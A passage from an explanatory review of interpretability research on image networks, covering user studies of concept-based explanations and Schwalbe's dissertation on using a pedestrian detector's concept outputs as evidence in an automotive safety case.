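| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the right scene the highest score. The researchers had chosen only photographs for which the true concept labels did this, so any shortfall from 100% came from mistakes in recognising concepts. A concept model that makes similar mistakes could mislead a reader just as badly.

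With about 31 people per group, the 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example images has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. The study does not show that the two are equally good either, since a moderate advantage in either direction would fit the data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what participants preferred. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how often each kind matched the network, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The share of correct scene choices hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The researchers acknowledge that developers may accept longer explanations than these participants did.

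The study used predefined, labelled concepts, but people, not trained concept models, identified them. If software fills in the scores, the reader no longer has to search the image for 32 concepts but does have to decide which scores to believe.

### Concepts compared with a grid of images

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* whether explanations help people find out what a network relies on. They generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. Colour and block shape also varied with the type of animal, and the trained network partly relied on both. Background and posture had no consistent effect on the network's answers.

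The researchers fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept 192 after excluding careless or confused answers. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw 50 images sorted by the network's output, with no further explanation, and was right 80.8% of the time. A second group saw how images changed when the network's output was gradually shifted, and was right 84.5% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. The third group saw concepts and was right only 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

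Calling every attribute relevant would have scored 60%, and calling every one irrelevant 40%, so the concept explanations seem to have misled people. They consisted of example images with highlighted regions, and the highlighting often covered the whole animal, which could equally indicate its colour, shape or posture.

Sixt and colleagues extracted these concepts from a layer automatically, without supervision, and showed them without names. The five they selected also correlated only weakly with the network's output, at 0.21 to 0.34. With a model trained on colour labels, participants would at least have known that the highlighted property was colour. The result is a strong reason for caution about unnamed concepts, but it does not show how people would do with a named output such as "arm".

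The earlier experiment in which 30 practitioners deleted implausible concepts from a bottleneck is closer to that case, because those concepts had names and trained vectors. But it tested whether people could improve a classifier, not whether they could predict its answers. To test whether body-part masks help engineers, researchers could give two groups the same detector alarms, show the masks to only one group, and count the real errors each group finds in an hour.

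### Concept outputs in a safety argument

In Schwalbe's dissertation, concept outputs are also meant for the people who decide whether a car is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers often support that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles, requires one. A companion document, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, for example when a camera system does not recognise an unusual object.

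The evidence ISO 26262 suggests for software includes human inspection and tests derived from written requirements. Both are difficult with a neural network, because people can't read its weights and its outputs cover few of the words in the requirements. Schwalbe's template for the safety argument divides a detector's failures into three groups: poor performance in ordinary conditions, sensitivity to disturbances such as noise, and faulty internal concepts or logic. Concept outputs mainly provide evidence about the last group.

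| Claim in the safety argument | Evidence from concept models | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| The detector represents body parts | Overlap between predicted and true masks | Do the person boxes depend on them? |
| Related parts have similar representations | Cosine similarity | Does it only reflect parts that appear together? |
| Distance does not distort the representation | Separate results for near and distant people | What about people outside the tested range? |
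| The detector's logic is plausible | Rules that imitate its answers | Could different logic give the same answers? |
| The outputs obey known rules | Consistency scores and alarms | Do the detector and concept models fail together? |

Schwalbe supports the first claim with the example of a person standing behind a parked car with only the face visible. If facial features make no difference to the detector's activations, the detector cannot detect this person. A very low concept score is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the information is missing.

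The dissertation also suggests that body parts are easier to read out from better detectors. The evidence includes two SSD detectors with the same design, one trained on rendered street scenes and the other on real ones. The text describes the detector trained on real scenes as about 1.5 times better, but the other detector has the higher concept scores in the published table. Even without this contradiction, two detectors would be too few to establish a correlation.

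A safety case must also justify the assumptions that connect its evidence to its claims. For concept outputs, the main assumption is that the "arm" score tracks arms, so the safety case should include the alignment test results.

The standards that Schwalbe reviewed in 2022 gave little guidance on neural networks. ISO/PAS 21448 did not address their specific problems, and IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, advised against using AI in safety-critical functions. ISO 21448 has since become a full standard (2022), and ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, appeared in 2024.

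Schwalbe did this research at the car supplier Continental, partly within a German government-funded project on testing AI for automated driving. The intended application was a pedestrian detector that can trigger emergency braking, with a monitor whose results feed into the final decision to brake. Missing a pedestrian could lead to a collision, and braking unnecessarily could cause a rear-end collision. The experiments used stored images, and the dissertation left out integration into a vehicle's hardware, so the work shows how one could produce the evidence but not how concept outputs perform in a car.
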